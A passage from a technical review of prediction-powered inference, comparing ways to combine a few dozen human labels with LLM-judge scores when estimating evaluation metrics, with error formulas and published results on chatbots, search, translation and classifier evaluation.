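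The Chatbot Arena comparison is the closest to the evaluation of language models. In it, the adapted predictor with one weight did worse than the human votes alone. The analysis ranked 20 models by estimating 19 numbers at once, one for each model except the baseline. With fewer votes, every method that used predictions became unstable.

Replying to Mani and colleagues, Vadlamani and colleagues call their method a "cheap lunch" and recommend always adapting a pretrained model. The guarantee behind this recommendation again applies in the limit of many labels, and the joint version has two weights to estimate instead of one. For the lasso, the training error r is at most proportional to s log(p)/n_tr, where p is the number of available features, s is the number that matter, and n_tr is now the number of labels that train each model. With 5 useful features out of 100, this ratio is about 0.05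 with 450 training labels and 0.64 with 36. The "cheap lunch" description may well be accurate with 500 labels, but the smallest sample in the table has 100, and the bound gives little reason to expect it to be accurate with 40.

### A few dozen labels

Cross-prediction remains unbiased with 40 labels, since the proof does not depend on the sample size or on the quality of the models. The confidence interval and the optimality claim are less secure, because both rely on models that vary little from one training sample to another. Ten models trained on 36 labels each may still differ a good deal from those that another 40 labels would have produced.

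The exact error formulas for a fixed judge don't apply to cross-prediction either. They assume a single predictor with one mean, one variance and one covariance with the human labels. In cross-prediction these quantities differ between models and depend on the labels, and with 40 labels and ten folds, any two models share 32 of their 36 training labels. A team should therefore not use the break-even tables for fixed judges to assess a trained judge, especially with a correlation measured on the training labels. A linear model fitted to 40 labels using ten useless features will appear to explain about 26% of the variance in those labels on average.

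Very good systems also make training difficult. When people accept 95% of answers, a training set of 36 labels has about a 16% chance of containing no rejected answers, in which case a model can't learn from it what a bad answer looks like. Even a large sample doesn't help if the informative cases are rare. In an advertising dataset where few users made a purchase, Chen found that nominal 95% PPI++ intervals had only 85% coverage on samples of 30,000 users.

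With a few dozen labels, it makes sense to learn as few numbers as possible, starting with the weight. For a yes-or-no judge, no further recalibration is needed. Learning a separate acceptance rate for each of five scores can also help if the relation is strongly curved, as in the example above. Fine-tuning a model on 36 labels is much riskier.

Labels from an earlier evaluation of a similar system are a better source of training data. The team can use them to train the judge, recalibrate its scores or improve its prompt, and then keep the judge fixed while collecting 40 new labels. The old labels don't have to represent the new system, because a mismatch makes the judge less accurate but doesn't bias the estimate. All the new labels go towards the estimate, and the exact formulas apply again. This is particularly useful for prompts, which are awkward to cross-fit because someone would have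 to write a separate prompt for each fold without remembering anything about that fold's labels.

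## Lowering the cost of estimating the weight

Error in the estimated weight reduces the benefit of using a judge, and with very few labels it can eliminate that benefit. Eyre and Madras (2025), in *Regression for the Mean*, treat estimating the weight as a regression problem. The best weight, σ_fy/σ_f², is the slope of the least-squares line that predicts human labels from verdicts. A least-squares slope fitted to 20 points is unreliable, so a weight estimated from 20 labels is too. The standard remedies for unreliable slopes should therefore also help with weights.

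### Ridge and sigmoid regression

Ridge regression penalises large slopes by adding a positive number, α, to the denominator:

λ̂_ridge = σ̂_fy / (σ̂_f² + α).

A larger α shrinks the weight towards zero, which moves the estimate towards the labels-only average. Eyre and Madras choose α by cross-validation. They fit the slope on some of the labelled items, predict the others, and keep the α that predicts best. They call the method Ridge-PPI.

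Their other method, Sigmoid-PPI, replaces the line with an S-shaped curve,

g(F) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aF + b)),

fits a and b to the labels, again with a penalty, and uses g(F) as the prediction in ordinary PPI. The curve stays between 0 and 1, which suits yes-or-no labels and a judge with graded scores. If the judge also answers yes or no, the curve takes only two values and is equivalent to a weight between −1 and 1, so any advantage has to come from that limit and the penalty.

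Eyre and Madras tested both methods on more than 50,000 prompts and answers from several language models, using human labels that marked each answer as a refusal or not. They estimated the refusal rate from small labelled samples and 1,000 unlabelled items, drawing new samples 350 times for each number of labels. Over the whole dataset, both methods had lower error than PPI++ at all the small sample sizes. At the smallest, their average absolute error was more than a quarter lower than that of the labels-only estimator.

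The results for single language models varied more. On some, PPI++ reduced the absolute error by about 30%, and the new methods did about as well. On others, PPI++ had up to 20% more error than the estimate from the labels alone, while the new methods had 10% less. If the errors have similar distributions, the last two figures correspond to relative MSEs of about 1.44 and 0.81.

Eyre and Madras attribute the failures to judges whose scores vary little, because dividing by a small σ_f² magnifies any error in the estimated covariance. This can't be the whole explanation, because doubling every score quadruples σ_f² and halves the weight but leaves the PPI++ estimate unchanged. For yes-or-no verdicts, however, a small variance means that the judge gives nearly every output the same verdict, and such lopsided data make the weight noisy. Their formula for the added variance also includes an incorrect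 term, 2μ_f²Var(λ̂), because it omits the covariance between the two terms of the estimator that contain λ̂. Including that covariance cancels the incorrect term exactly.

Without the extra term, the best α has a simple form. Suppose the team estimates the weight from k separate labels, with a large pool, and C_k is again the average squared error of the covariance. The best penalty is α = σ_f²C_k/σ_fy², and it gives

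relative MSE = 1 − ρ² × σ_fy²/(σ_fy² + C_k).

This is never above 1. In the running example, estimating the weight from five separate labels gives a relative MSE of 1.10 without the ridge penalty and 0.85 with it. With 20 such labels, the values are 0.76 and 0.74, so the penalty helps little. In Eyre and Madras's experiments, Ridge-PPI likewise became almost indistinguishable from PPI++ as the number of labels grew beyond about 20.

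The best α is hard to choose because it depends on C_k/σ_fy², the size of the covariance error relative to the covariance. A team that knew this ratio would already know whether its judge was worth using. Cross-validation must estimate the ratio from the same few labels.

Software can shrink the weight without the user's knowledge. Eyre and Madras found that an open-source implementation of PPI++ divides the covariance by n instead of n − 1 and restricts the weight to values between 0 and 1. With Gaussian data, cutting off negative weights removes half of the error that a useless judge adds, because its estimated weight is negative half of the time. However, it also prevents the team from using a judge that reliably gives higher scores to what people dislike.

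### Which variance to divide by

To estimate the weight, PPI++ divides the covariance by the variance of the predictions in the pool, or in the pool and the labelled items together. The textbook control variate divides by the variance of the predictions on the labelled items alone. Cortinovis and Caron give both formulas. When the pool has thousands of predictions, its variance estimate is far more precise, so it looks like the obvious choice.

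Dividing by the pool's variance is the wrong choice for a good judge. Suppose the judge's scores match people's exactly. The sample covariance then equals the variance of the labelled items' scores, so dividing by that variance gives a weight of exactly 1, and the estimate is the pool average, which is correct. Dividing by the pool's variance instead gives the erratic weights described earlier for a perfect judge, because the pool's variance, though more precise, does not share the covariance's error and so cannot cancel it.

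With Gaussian data and a large pool, we can compare the two exactly. Dividing by the pool's variance gives the earlier formula, rearranged:

relative MSE = (n − (n − 2)ρ²) / (n − 1).

Even at ρ = 1 this is 2/(n − 1), not zero.

For the other denominator, write S for the sum of squared deviations of the labelled verdicts from their mean. A fitted line has an error variance at μ_f of

(σ_y²(1 − ρ²)/n) × (1 + n(μ_f − f̄)²/S).

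The squared gap (μ_f − f̄)² averages σ_f²/n, it is independent of S, and 1/S averages 1/((n − 3)σ_f²). The last bracket therefore averages 1 + 1/(n − 3), and

relative MSE = (1 − ρ²)(n − 2)/(n − 3).

This is the classical result for control variates from Lavenberg and Welch's 1981 paper, and it falls to zero for a perfect judge. For 20 labels the two formulas give:

| Correlation ρ | Pool's variance | Labelled items' variance |
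|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Both formulas equal 1 at ρ² = 1/(n − 2), so the choice of denominator doesn't affect whether a judge is worth using. Using the labelled variance gives a larger gain when ρ² is above that value and a slightly larger loss when ρ² is below it.

Yes-or-no data show the same pattern, but the choice of variance matters only with a better judge. For the running example, listing all possible samples of 20 gives a relative MSE of 0.75 with the pool's variance and 0.76 with the labelled items' own variance. For a judge that accepts 95% of good outputs and rejects 90% of bad ones, the values are 0.48 and 0.40. When all 20 verdicts agree, the line's slope is undefined, and this calculation uses a weight of zero.

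The choice of variance makes the largest difference when the judge is perfect and the system is very good. With 50 labels and an acceptance rate of 95%, the single-sample estimator has a relative MSE of 1.05 with the pool's variance, which is worse than using the labels alone, and 0.20 with the labelled variance. All of the remaining error comes from the 8% of samples that contain no rejected answer.

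### Fixing the weight in advance

Many teams evaluate a new version of the same system every few weeks with the same judge. They can estimate the weight from the old labels and use all the new ones to estimate the average. Because the weight doesn't depend on the new labels, the estimate is unbiased and the usual variance estimate is correct on average. In the running example, if the old system resembled the new one, the error in a weight estimated from 400 old labels would add less than 0.01 to the relative MSE.

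The new system may differ from the old one. The table shows what happens if the team fixes the weight at 0.6, which is about right for systems with acceptance rates between 50% and 80%, or at a more cautious 0.4. The judge has the same error rates as in the running example, the pool is large, and the last two columns repeat the earlier results for 40 labels.

| True acceptance rate θ | Fixed at 0.6 | Fixed at 0.4 | Single-sample, 40 labels | Cross-fitted, 40 labels |
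|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 95% | 1.14 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.11 |

A fixed weight of 0.4 is never far from the best entry in its row. Its relative MSE is a few points worse at θ = 50%, but it avoids the loss that a weight of 0.6 causes at θ = 95%. The relative MSE of a fixed weight doesn't depend on n, so fixed weights compare more favourably with estimated ones when there are fewer labels. With 10 labels and θ = 80%, the single-sample estimator has a relative MSE of 0.81 and the cross-fitted one 1.22, while a fixed weight of 0.4 still gives 0.69.

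A fixed weight is risky if the judge stops working, perhaps because the new version writes in a style the judge grades poorly. If the judge becomes useless but accepts as often as before, a fixed weight of 0.4 gives a relative MSE of 1.17 at θ = 80%, however many labels the team collects. Under Gaussian theory, estimating the weight raises the MSE by less than 3% with 40 labels, and the increase shrinks with more labels.

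### Borrowing from other tasks

When a benchmark has many categories, each can be treated as a task, with labels from the other tasks available at the same time. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) uses those labels to recalibrate the judge. For each task, its main method, GREPPI, fits an increasing curve from judge scores to human scores, using the labels from all the other tasks. It then applies PPI to the task with the recalibrated scores and a weight that is either set to 1 or estimated from the task's own labels.

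The method assumes that the judge's scores relate to people's scores in roughly the same way on every task. Only the estimate's accuracy depends on this assumption. With a weight of 1, the estimate is unbiased even if the curve relating the two sets of scores is wrong, because that curve is fitted to labels from other tasks. Estimating the weight reintroduces the small bias of PPI++. The confidence intervals are valid in the limit of many labels.

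Emmenegger and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling the scores cannot improve on PPI++, because neither changes their correlation with the labels. Any gain has to come from a curved relation between scores and labels, as with recalibration on a single task. But the theorem compares estimators that use their best weights, so it ignores the error added by estimating those weights. Using a slope learned from other tasks with a weight of 1 is equivalent to borrowing a weight from those tasks, and the previous table shows that a borrowed weight can beat an estimated one when labels are few.

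The method was applied to political steering, to test whether a language model gives a substantively different answer when the user mentions a race or a party. Each of the 72 tasks compared two versions of the prompt on one model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.0 Pro) over 186 questions about the 2024 US election. People rated how similar the two answers were in meaning, and GPT-5-mini was the LLM judge. With 40 labelled pairs per task and about five ratings per pair, the human labels took 14,400 ratings from 5,760 participants.

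GREPPI gave narrower intervals than the alternatives, but the true averages for these data are unknown, so Emmenegger and colleagues could not measure error or coverage. They therefore ran a second experiment that treated GPT-5-mini's scores as the truth and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, with 100 draws of labels per task. GREPPI had the lowest MSE. When the weight was estimated, every method had poor coverage at small sample sizes. Fixing the weight at 1 improved coverage throughout and barely changed GREPPI's MSE, since the curve had already put the scores on the right scale.

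In simulations where the relation between scores and labels varied across tasks, from a steep early rise to a late one, the pooled curve fitted none of the tasks well, and GREPPI's estimates became noisier but remained unbiased. A variant called AREPPI mixes the pooled curve with one fitted to the task's own labels. It did better than GREPPI on dissimilar tasks but worse on very similar ones, because it uses some of the task's labels to learn how much weight to give the pooled curve.

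### Shrinking towards the judge's average

A constant error in the judge's scores cancels out of PPI++, so the estimate is no better when the judge's average is nearly right than when it is far off. Yet a judge with a nearly correct average could be very useful, even if it often disagreed with people on individual outputs.

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, use this information when a team estimates many averages at once. For category j, let θ̂_j be the PPI++ estimate, V_j its variance and f̄_j the judge's average on the pool. Their estimator, PAS, mixes the two:

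θ̂_j,PAS = s_j θ̂_j + (1 − s_j) f̄_j, with s_j = ω/(ω + V_j).

Categories with noisier PPI++ estimates move further towards the judge's average. The number ω is the same for all of them, and the data determine it as follows. With a large pool, the MSE of the mixture is s_j²V_j + (1 − s_j)²B_j², where B_j is the judge's bias in that category. The squared gap (θ̂_j − f̄_j)² overestimates B_j² by V_j on average, so subtracting V_j gives an unbiased estimate of it. Substituting this into the MSE gives

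(2s_j − 1)V_j + (1 − s_j)²(θ̂_j − f̄_j)².

PAS averages this over the categories and picks the ω that makes the average smallest. (For small pools there is an extra term for the covariance between θ̂_j and f̄_j.)

Li and Ignatiadis assume that the categories are random draws from a common population, with no limit on how much they differ. They prove that as the number of categories grows, their estimator's MSE, averaged over categories, is at most that of PPI++ or of the judge's average, whichever is lower. The main proof treats the variances and covariances as known, so it leaves out the error added by estimating the weights. A version called UniPAS avoids the need to know them by using one weight for all categories. Neither version comes with confidence intervals.

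Suppose PPI++ has a standard error of 5.3 points in each of many categories, as it does with 40 labels in the running example, and the judge's bias is typically 6 points. PAS then gives the judge's average a share of about 44%, and the typical error falls to 4.0 points. But in a category where the judge is off by 15 points, the PAS estimate has a bias of 6.6 points and a typical error of 7.2 points, so a team that cares about that category would do better with PPI++.

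The experiments covered average ratings for 200 products on Amazon and the share of spiral galaxies in 100 regions. One fifth of the items had labels, which means roughly 40 to 180 per product. The predictor for the reviews was BERT, an early language model, before and after extra training on reviews of other products. Relative to the labels alone, the MSEs were:

| Estimator | Amazon, original BERT | Amazon, retrained BERT | Galaxies |
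|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's average | 1.70 | 0.16 | 3.47 |
| PPI++, own weight per problem | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| PPI++, one shared weight | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| PAS | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

PAS had the lowest error in all three settings, and its error was little more than half that of PPI++ when the predictor's averages were good. Sharing a single weight made almost no difference. At these sample sizes a separate weight for each product is already fairly accurate, so the experiment provides little evidence about sharing weights with 10 or 20 labels per problem. On the galaxies, PAS was closer to the truth than the labels alone in 67% of regions, about the same share as PPI++, so its lower average error did not come from improving the estimates in more regions.

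### A prior on the judge's bias

A team running a single evaluation has no other categories from which to learn how biased the judge usually is. In FAB-PPI ("frequentist, assisted by Bayes"), a method by Cortinovis and Caron, the team instead assumes a prior distribution for the judge's average error, concentrated around zero. The method then shrinks the estimated correction according to that prior.

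The method is easiest to follow with a Gaussian prior. If the prior's standard deviation equals the standard error of the correction, as in the paper, the method halves the correction. This reduces the correction's variance to a quarter but leaves half of the judge's bias in the estimate. With a large pool, the MSE falls as long as the judge's bias is less than about 1.7 standard errors of the original estimate. In the running example with 40 labels, the bias is 2 points and the standard error is 5.3, so the typical error would fall to about 2.8 points.

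Cortinovis and Caron recommend a different prior, the horseshoe, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. It shrinks small corrections strongly and leaves large ones almost unchanged. The prior has less influence as the number of labels grows, so the estimate converges to the true value.

The method calculates confidence regions separately, using the procedure that gives the shortest regions on average under the prior among all those with the required coverage at every possible value of the bias. A wrong prior therefore makes the regions longer but does not reduce their coverage. The coverage guarantee requires the estimated correction to be normally distributed with a known standard error, so it holds only in the limit of many labels.

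In simulations with 200 labels, the FAB-PPI intervals were shorter than those of PPI++ when the predictor was nearly unbiased and longer when it was moderately biased. With still larger biases, the intervals under the horseshoe prior returned to the length of the PPI++ intervals, while those under the Gaussian prior kept growing. On the AlphaFold, galaxy and Amazon forest data, Cortinovis and Caron measured lower MSE and narrower intervals than with PPI++, at similar coverage. For one of the two coefficients in a regression on census data, both priors did worse than PPI++ when labels were few, but the horseshoe prior matched PPI++ as the number of labels grew. All the simulations used at least 100 labels, so they don't show how the intervals behave with 20 or 40.

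### Why an assumption about the judge remains

For a single average, no method can gain from a good judge without ever losing from a bad one. Suppose the human labels are Gaussian and the judge's scores are pure noise. A classical result in decision theory implies that any estimator other than the plain average of the labels then has a higher MSE than the plain average at some value of θ. A method could avoid this only by using the plain average whenever the judge is useless, but we can't tell with certainty from the labels when that is the case.

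James and Stein showed in 1961 that an estimator of three or more means can have lower total mean-squared error than the plain averages, whatever the true means are. Some individual estimates can still get worse, which is why the guarantee for PAS is about the error averaged over categories.

So the team has to decide which assumption would do the least harm if it were wrong. A bad fixed weight increases the variance by a constant factor, but the error still falls with more labels. A bad assumption about the judge's average can leave an error that more labels don't remove. At a true acceptance rate of 95%, the judge in the running example is 8 points too low, and halving the correction leaves the estimate 4 points too low even with 4,000 labels. The plain average of the human labels is that accurate with 30 labels.

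## Measured gains in evaluations of machine learning systems

In published evaluations, a good predictor has usually improved estimates as much as 10% to 60% more human labels would. The larger gains came from predictors whose correlation with the labels was about 0.6, close to that of the judge in the running example.

### Vision models, proteins and chatbots

Boyeau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark without using a separate judge. Y was 1 if the classifier named the image correctly, and F was the classifier's own confidence in its answer. They kept the labels of a small random set of images, treated the remaining images as the pool, and repeated this 250 times. The effective sample size was about 50% larger than the number of labels, which implies a squared correlation between Y and F of about 0.33.

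PPI with a weight of 1 did as well as PPI++ here, as one would expect if the confidences were well calibrated. For example, a well-calibrated classifier is right on 70% of the images where its confidence is 70%. The best line for predicting correctness from confidence would then have a slope of 1, so the best weight would be 1.

Another experiment compared seven models that predict how mutations affect a protein. It estimated the correlation between each model's predictions and laboratory measurements across 536,962 pairs of mutations, using another model, VESPA, to predict the measurements. PPI++ again raised the effective sample size by about 50%, but PPI did worse than using the measurements alone. With 500 labels, a mediocre predictor called CARP still added 10%, and even a very poor one did no visible harm. A poor predictor could do more harm with fewer labels. By the Gaussian formula,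 the loss from estimating the weight of a useless predictor is only 0.2% with 500 labels, far too small to see on a graph, but 5% with 20.

The chatbot data consisted of 3,355 comparisons between answers from six language models, with GPT-4 as the judge. Boyeau and colleagues estimated each model's strength with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two strengths determines the probability of a win. The effective sample size rose by 20–25% for this task and by up to 50% for the simpler task of estimating GPT-3.5 Turbo's average win rate. Vadlamani and colleagues found no gain from PPI++ when they ranked 20 chatbots with 500 votes, so the benefit may depend on the number of strengths being estimated.

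The rankings improved much more than the estimates. With 1,000 protein labels, PPI++ made the correlation between the estimated and true rankings about five times higher. But the ranking method counted models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied, so slightly narrower intervals can break many ties. The effective sample size is a better measure of how much the predictions helped.

### Search results

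Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the method with only 30 labelled queries from a shopping-search benchmark. The target was Precision@4, the average share of the top four results that are relevant. Claude 3 models judged the results of 60,000 further queries. The relative MSE and the equivalent number of queries below follow from the reported standard errors:

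| Data used | Standard error, points | Relative MSE | Equivalent labelled queries | Cost of judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labelled queries | 4.45 | 1.00 | 30 | none |
| With Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | 0.75 | 40 | $79 |
| With Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | 0.62 | 48 | $946 |

Haiku's judgements replaced about 10 labelled queries, at a cost of $8 per labelled query replaced, and Sonnet's replaced about 18, at $51 each. Divekar found that 3,000 judged queries gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000. Judging only 3,000 with Sonnet would have cost about $47, or less than $3 for each labelled query replaced.

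The paper also reports that Haiku gave the lowest bias, at 0.29 points, compared with 1.04 for the human labels alone. A plain average of randomly chosen labels has no bias, so these differences probably come from the limited number of simulated samples and are no reason to prefer Haiku.

People label individual results, but Precision@4 is calculated for a whole query. Divekar converts the judge's probabilities for the individual results into an estimate of the query's Precision@4 by summing over all 16 possible patterns of relevant and irrelevant results, assuming that the results are independent. For this metric, the sum equals the average of the four probabilities, so the independence assumption is unnecessary.

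In a production search system, Divekar ranked three variants using 8,400 automated judgements and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours to collect. A live experiment confirmed the ranking, and the best variant raised daily sales by about 4%. This is encouraging, but a random ranking of three variants would be correct one time in six. The automated judgements alone could not separate the variants, which Divekar attributes to an upward bias that inflated all their scores similarly. However, an equal bias would not change the differences between scores, so a more likely cause is that the judge understated those differences.

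### Machine translation

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* applied PPI to comparisons between translation systems. The study used six datasets from WMT, an annual translation competition, each with 11 to 17 systems, 25 to 35 automatic metrics and 1,098 to 1,955 source texts. For each pair of systems, Y was the difference between the human scores of their translations of the same text, and F was the difference between the metric's scores. With a large pool and the best weight, the share of human labels that a metric saves equals the squared correlation between Y and F. The study averaged this share over all pairs of systems.

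| Dataset | Best metric | Median metric | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 15.5% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 13.5% | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 9.3% | 3.7% | 0.5% |

The best metrics here are neural networks from the MetricX and COMET families. BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, saves almost nothing. On the 2023 English–Chinese data, the best metric saved 18.6%.

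The savings are small partly because differences between systems are harder to predict than the scores of single systems. On the Czech–Ukrainian data, the average correlation was 0.25 for differences and 0.43 for scores.

It still helps to have people score the same texts for both systems. On the English–German data, using different texts for each system multiplied the variance of the human-only comparison by 2.3 on average, for the same number of labels. Using the same texts therefore helped far more than the best metric did. On the two 2023 datasets, using different texts raised the variance by only 16–18%, about the same size as the gain from the best English–Chinese metric.

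The study also drew repeated samples of 20 to 200 labelled texts and 800 unlabelled ones. PPI++ detected real differences more often than the human scores alone, and its 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals from GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, contained it only about 30% of the time without human scores. The study also counted how many labels each metric saved in reaching 80% power. Metrics with higher squared correlations did save more labels, and the correlation between squared correlation and labels saved ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across the datasets.

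With 20 labels, the usual significance test produced too many false positives. In simulations with no true difference, a test at the nominal 5% level had a false-positive rate of 7.2% with a metric of correlation 0.3 and 10.4% with a metric of correlation 0.7. With heavy-tailed scores, the rate for the 0.7 metric rose to 12.3%. The rate for the human-only test never exceeded 5.9%. A better metric made the problem worse because it reduces the variance of the estimate, so underestimating that variance by the same amount has a larger effect on the test.

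A permutation test kept the rate close to 5% in all these cases. It centres the metric's differences, randomly flips the signs of the human and metric differences together, and recalculates the weight and the estimate. Repeating this many times shows how large an estimate chance alone would produce. The test assumes the differences are distributed symmetrically around their means.

### Are these correlations high enough for a few dozen labels?

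The table applies the Gaussian break-even rule, 2 + 1/ρ² labels for the single-sample estimator and twice as many for the cross-fitted one, to the squared correlations implied by the measured gains:

| Evaluation and predictor | Squared correlation | Break-even, single-sample | Break-even, cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results, Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.38 | about 5 | about 9 |
| Image classifiers, own confidence | 0.33 | about 5 | about 10 |
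| Search results, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.25 | about 6 | about 12 |
| Protein models, CARP | 0.09 | about 13 | about 26 |
| English–German, best metric | 0.155 | about 8 | about 17 |
| English–German, median metric | 0.051 | about 22 | about 43 |
| English–German, BLEU | 0.013 | about 79 | about 158 |

With 40 labels, the language-model judge and the classifiers' confidences are easily good enough to reduce MSE. The best translation metric is too, but estimating the weight shrinks its reduction from 15.5% to 12.5% with the single-sample estimator and to 9% with the cross-fitted one. The median metric gives a 2% reduction with the single-sample estimator and none with the cross-fitted one.

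These figures are optimistic for yes-or-no labels when nearly all outputs are good, where the exact break-even point can be several times higher.

### When the judge is weaker than the system

New systems are often better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a judge that is worse than the system it evaluates can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

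Let θ be the share of outputs that people accept, and suppose the judge agrees with people on at most a share θ of outputs. It then disagrees with them on at least a share 1 − θ, which is the share of bad outputs, those that people reject. Since the judge agrees with people on every bad output it rejects, it can only reach that level of disagreement by rejecting at least as many good outputs as bad ones. At least half of its rejections are therefore wrong.

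For yes-or-no values, the squared correlation is a product of two gaps:

ρ² = [P(Y=1 | F=1) − P(Y=1 | F=0)] × [P(F=1 | Y=1) − P(F=1 | Y=0)].

The first gap is the best weight for a large pool, and the second is the factor by which the judge shrinks differences between systems. In the running example they are 0.56 and 0.6. If at least half of the rejected outputs are good, P(Y=1 | F=0) is at least ½, so the first gap is at most ½. The second gap is at most 1, so their product ρ² is also at most ½. The judge can then at best halve the variance, which is equivalent to doubling the number of labels.

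This argument covers judges whose verdicts correlate positively with people's. The theorem also requires the judge to agree with people on at least half of the outputs, because the team could reverse the verdicts of a reliably wrong judge and they would then be very informative.

The limit is tighter for most systems. The best judge that satisfies the condition rejects every bad output and an equal number of good ones. Its squared correlation is 1 − 1/(2θ), which multiplies the effective number of labels by 2θ. For a system with an acceptance rate of θ = 0.8, the limit is 1.6. It approaches 2 only for nearly perfect systems, where estimating the weight from a few dozen labels works worst.

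Dorner and colleagues also proved that no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than PPI with the best weight if labels and verdicts are both yes-or-no, the items are a random sample, and the estimator uses no other information about them. Under these conditions, a correction can beat this limit only by accepting some bias, as methods that shrink towards the judge's average do.

The most important condition is that the judge's rate of agreement with people is no higher than the system's own score. If the judge grades questions with two possible answers by answering them itself, its agreement equals its accuracy, so the condition means that the judge is no better at the task than the system. But grading can be much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the errors that the system makes, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge with half as many errors as the system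 could in principle replace three quarters of the labels.

In the running example, the judge errs on 14% of outputs and the system on 20%, so ε is 0.7 and the limit is about 2.9, but the actual multiplier is 1.5. If the system's acceptance rate rises to 90%, the judge agrees with people 88% of the time, the original condition holds, and the multiplier falls to 1.3.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Dorner and colleagues used one model's predictions to grade another. The multiplier on the effective number of human labels stayed below 2, and was often far lower, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged which of two chatbot answers was better, the multiplier approached 2 for some models but never reached it. These figures are based on correlations over the full datasets and assume a large pool of unlabeled examples and a known best weight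 for the predictions, so a team with 40 labels would gain less.

When Llama 3.1 405B expressed uncertainty as a judge by giving a probability for each answer instead of a single choice, the multiplier rose somewhat for every model it graded. The multiplier slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects made little difference, and the multiplier stayed below 2 in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models.

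A judge that shares the system's mistakes helps even less. Suppose the task has two possible answers, and the system is right whenever the judge is right and sometimes when the judge is wrong. Whenever the system is wrong, the judge then gives the same wrong answer, so it marks all of the system's errors as correct. Dorner and colleagues proved that such a judge improves the estimate no more than 12.5% more human labels would.

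### Several judges at once

If one judge explains only a third of the variance in human labels, a second judge may explain some of the rest. With several judges, the best weights are the coefficients of a regression of the human labels on all of their verdicts, and the squared multiple correlation, R², replaces ρ². For two equally good judges whose verdicts have correlation c with each other,

R² = 2ρ²/(1 + c).

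One judge like the one in the running example has an R² of 0.34. Two such judges together have an R² of 0.37 if the correlation between their scores, c, is 0.8, and 0.45 if c is 0.5. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a second judge adds most when it is of a different kind.

Each additional judge also needs its own weight. For Gaussian data and a large pool, if the team fits a regression with k judges to the labelled items, the relative MSE is

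(1 − R²)(n − 2)/(n − k − 2).

With 40 labels and c = 0.8, this gives 0.68 for one judge and 0.66 for two. With 20 labels, it gives 0.70 and 0.71, so the second judge makes the estimate slightly worse. Six judges with 20 labels would multiply the remaining variance by 1.5.

Averaging the judges' verdicts avoids most of this loss, because the team then estimates only one weight. For equally good judges, the average has the same squared correlation as the best combination. With 20 labels, averaging the two judges gives 0.66. Separate weights are more useful when the judges differ a lot in quality and the team has many labels.

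The best choice of judge also depends on price. MultiPPI, a method presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, combines several judges under a fixed budget. In Divekar's search evaluation, Haiku cost a twelfth as much as Sonnet and added more than half as many effective labels, so a team with a small budget for judging might do best with Haiku alone.

### Targets that are not simple averages

A team that tests a filter for harmful messages usually wants to know the filter's true positive rate, the share of harmful messages it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags. Each rate is a ratio of two averages, and people have to decide which messages are harmful before the team can calculate either.

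Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend PPI to such targets. The team calculates the true positive rate from the human labels, from the judge's guesses on the same messages, and from the judge's guesses on all messages. It then adjusts the human-based estimate:

TPR = TPR(human, labelled) + ω × [TPR(judge, all) − TPR(judge, labelled)],

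where ω is again a weight estimated from the labels. In large samples, this is never less precise than using the human labels alone if the weight is right.

The correlation that determines the gain is no longer the one between Y and F. In large samples, the error of an estimated true positive rate behaves like the average of one number per message,

Y × (G − TPR) / P(Y=1),

where G is 1 if the filter flags the message and 0 if not. (Statisticians call this number the influence function.) It is zero for every harmless message. What matters is its correlation with the same expression calculated from the judge's guesses, so a judge can help with one rate and hardly at all with another.

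Suppose 10% of messages are harmful, and the filter flags 80% of these and 10% of the others. The judge identifies 90% of harmful messages and 90% of harmless ones correctly, and its errors are unrelated to the filter's. With 200 human labels, a large pool and the best weights, the large-sample formulas give:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled messages that count, on average | 20 | 180 |
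| Standard error, human labels only | 8.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Squared correlation | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Standard error with the judge | 7.5 points | 0.9 points |

The judge is correct for only half of the messages it labels harmful, but for almost 99% of those it labels harmless. So it helps most with the rate that the team could already estimate well.

Zou and colleagues also cover the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen harmful message higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. When harmful messages are rare, they usually cause most of the error in the AUC estimate, so a judge that identifies them poorly will do little to improve this estimate too.

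The exact formulas for averages do not apply here. With 40 labels, the team would have only four harmful messages on average, and ratios calculated from four messages are unstable with or without a judge.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared PPI with another method, DSL, for estimating logistic regression coefficients on four datasets of short texts. On average, both methods produced estimates closer to those of a reference model than a small number of expert labels alone did. DSL did better than PPI overall, but its performance varied more across datasets.

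### Labelled items that are not a random sample

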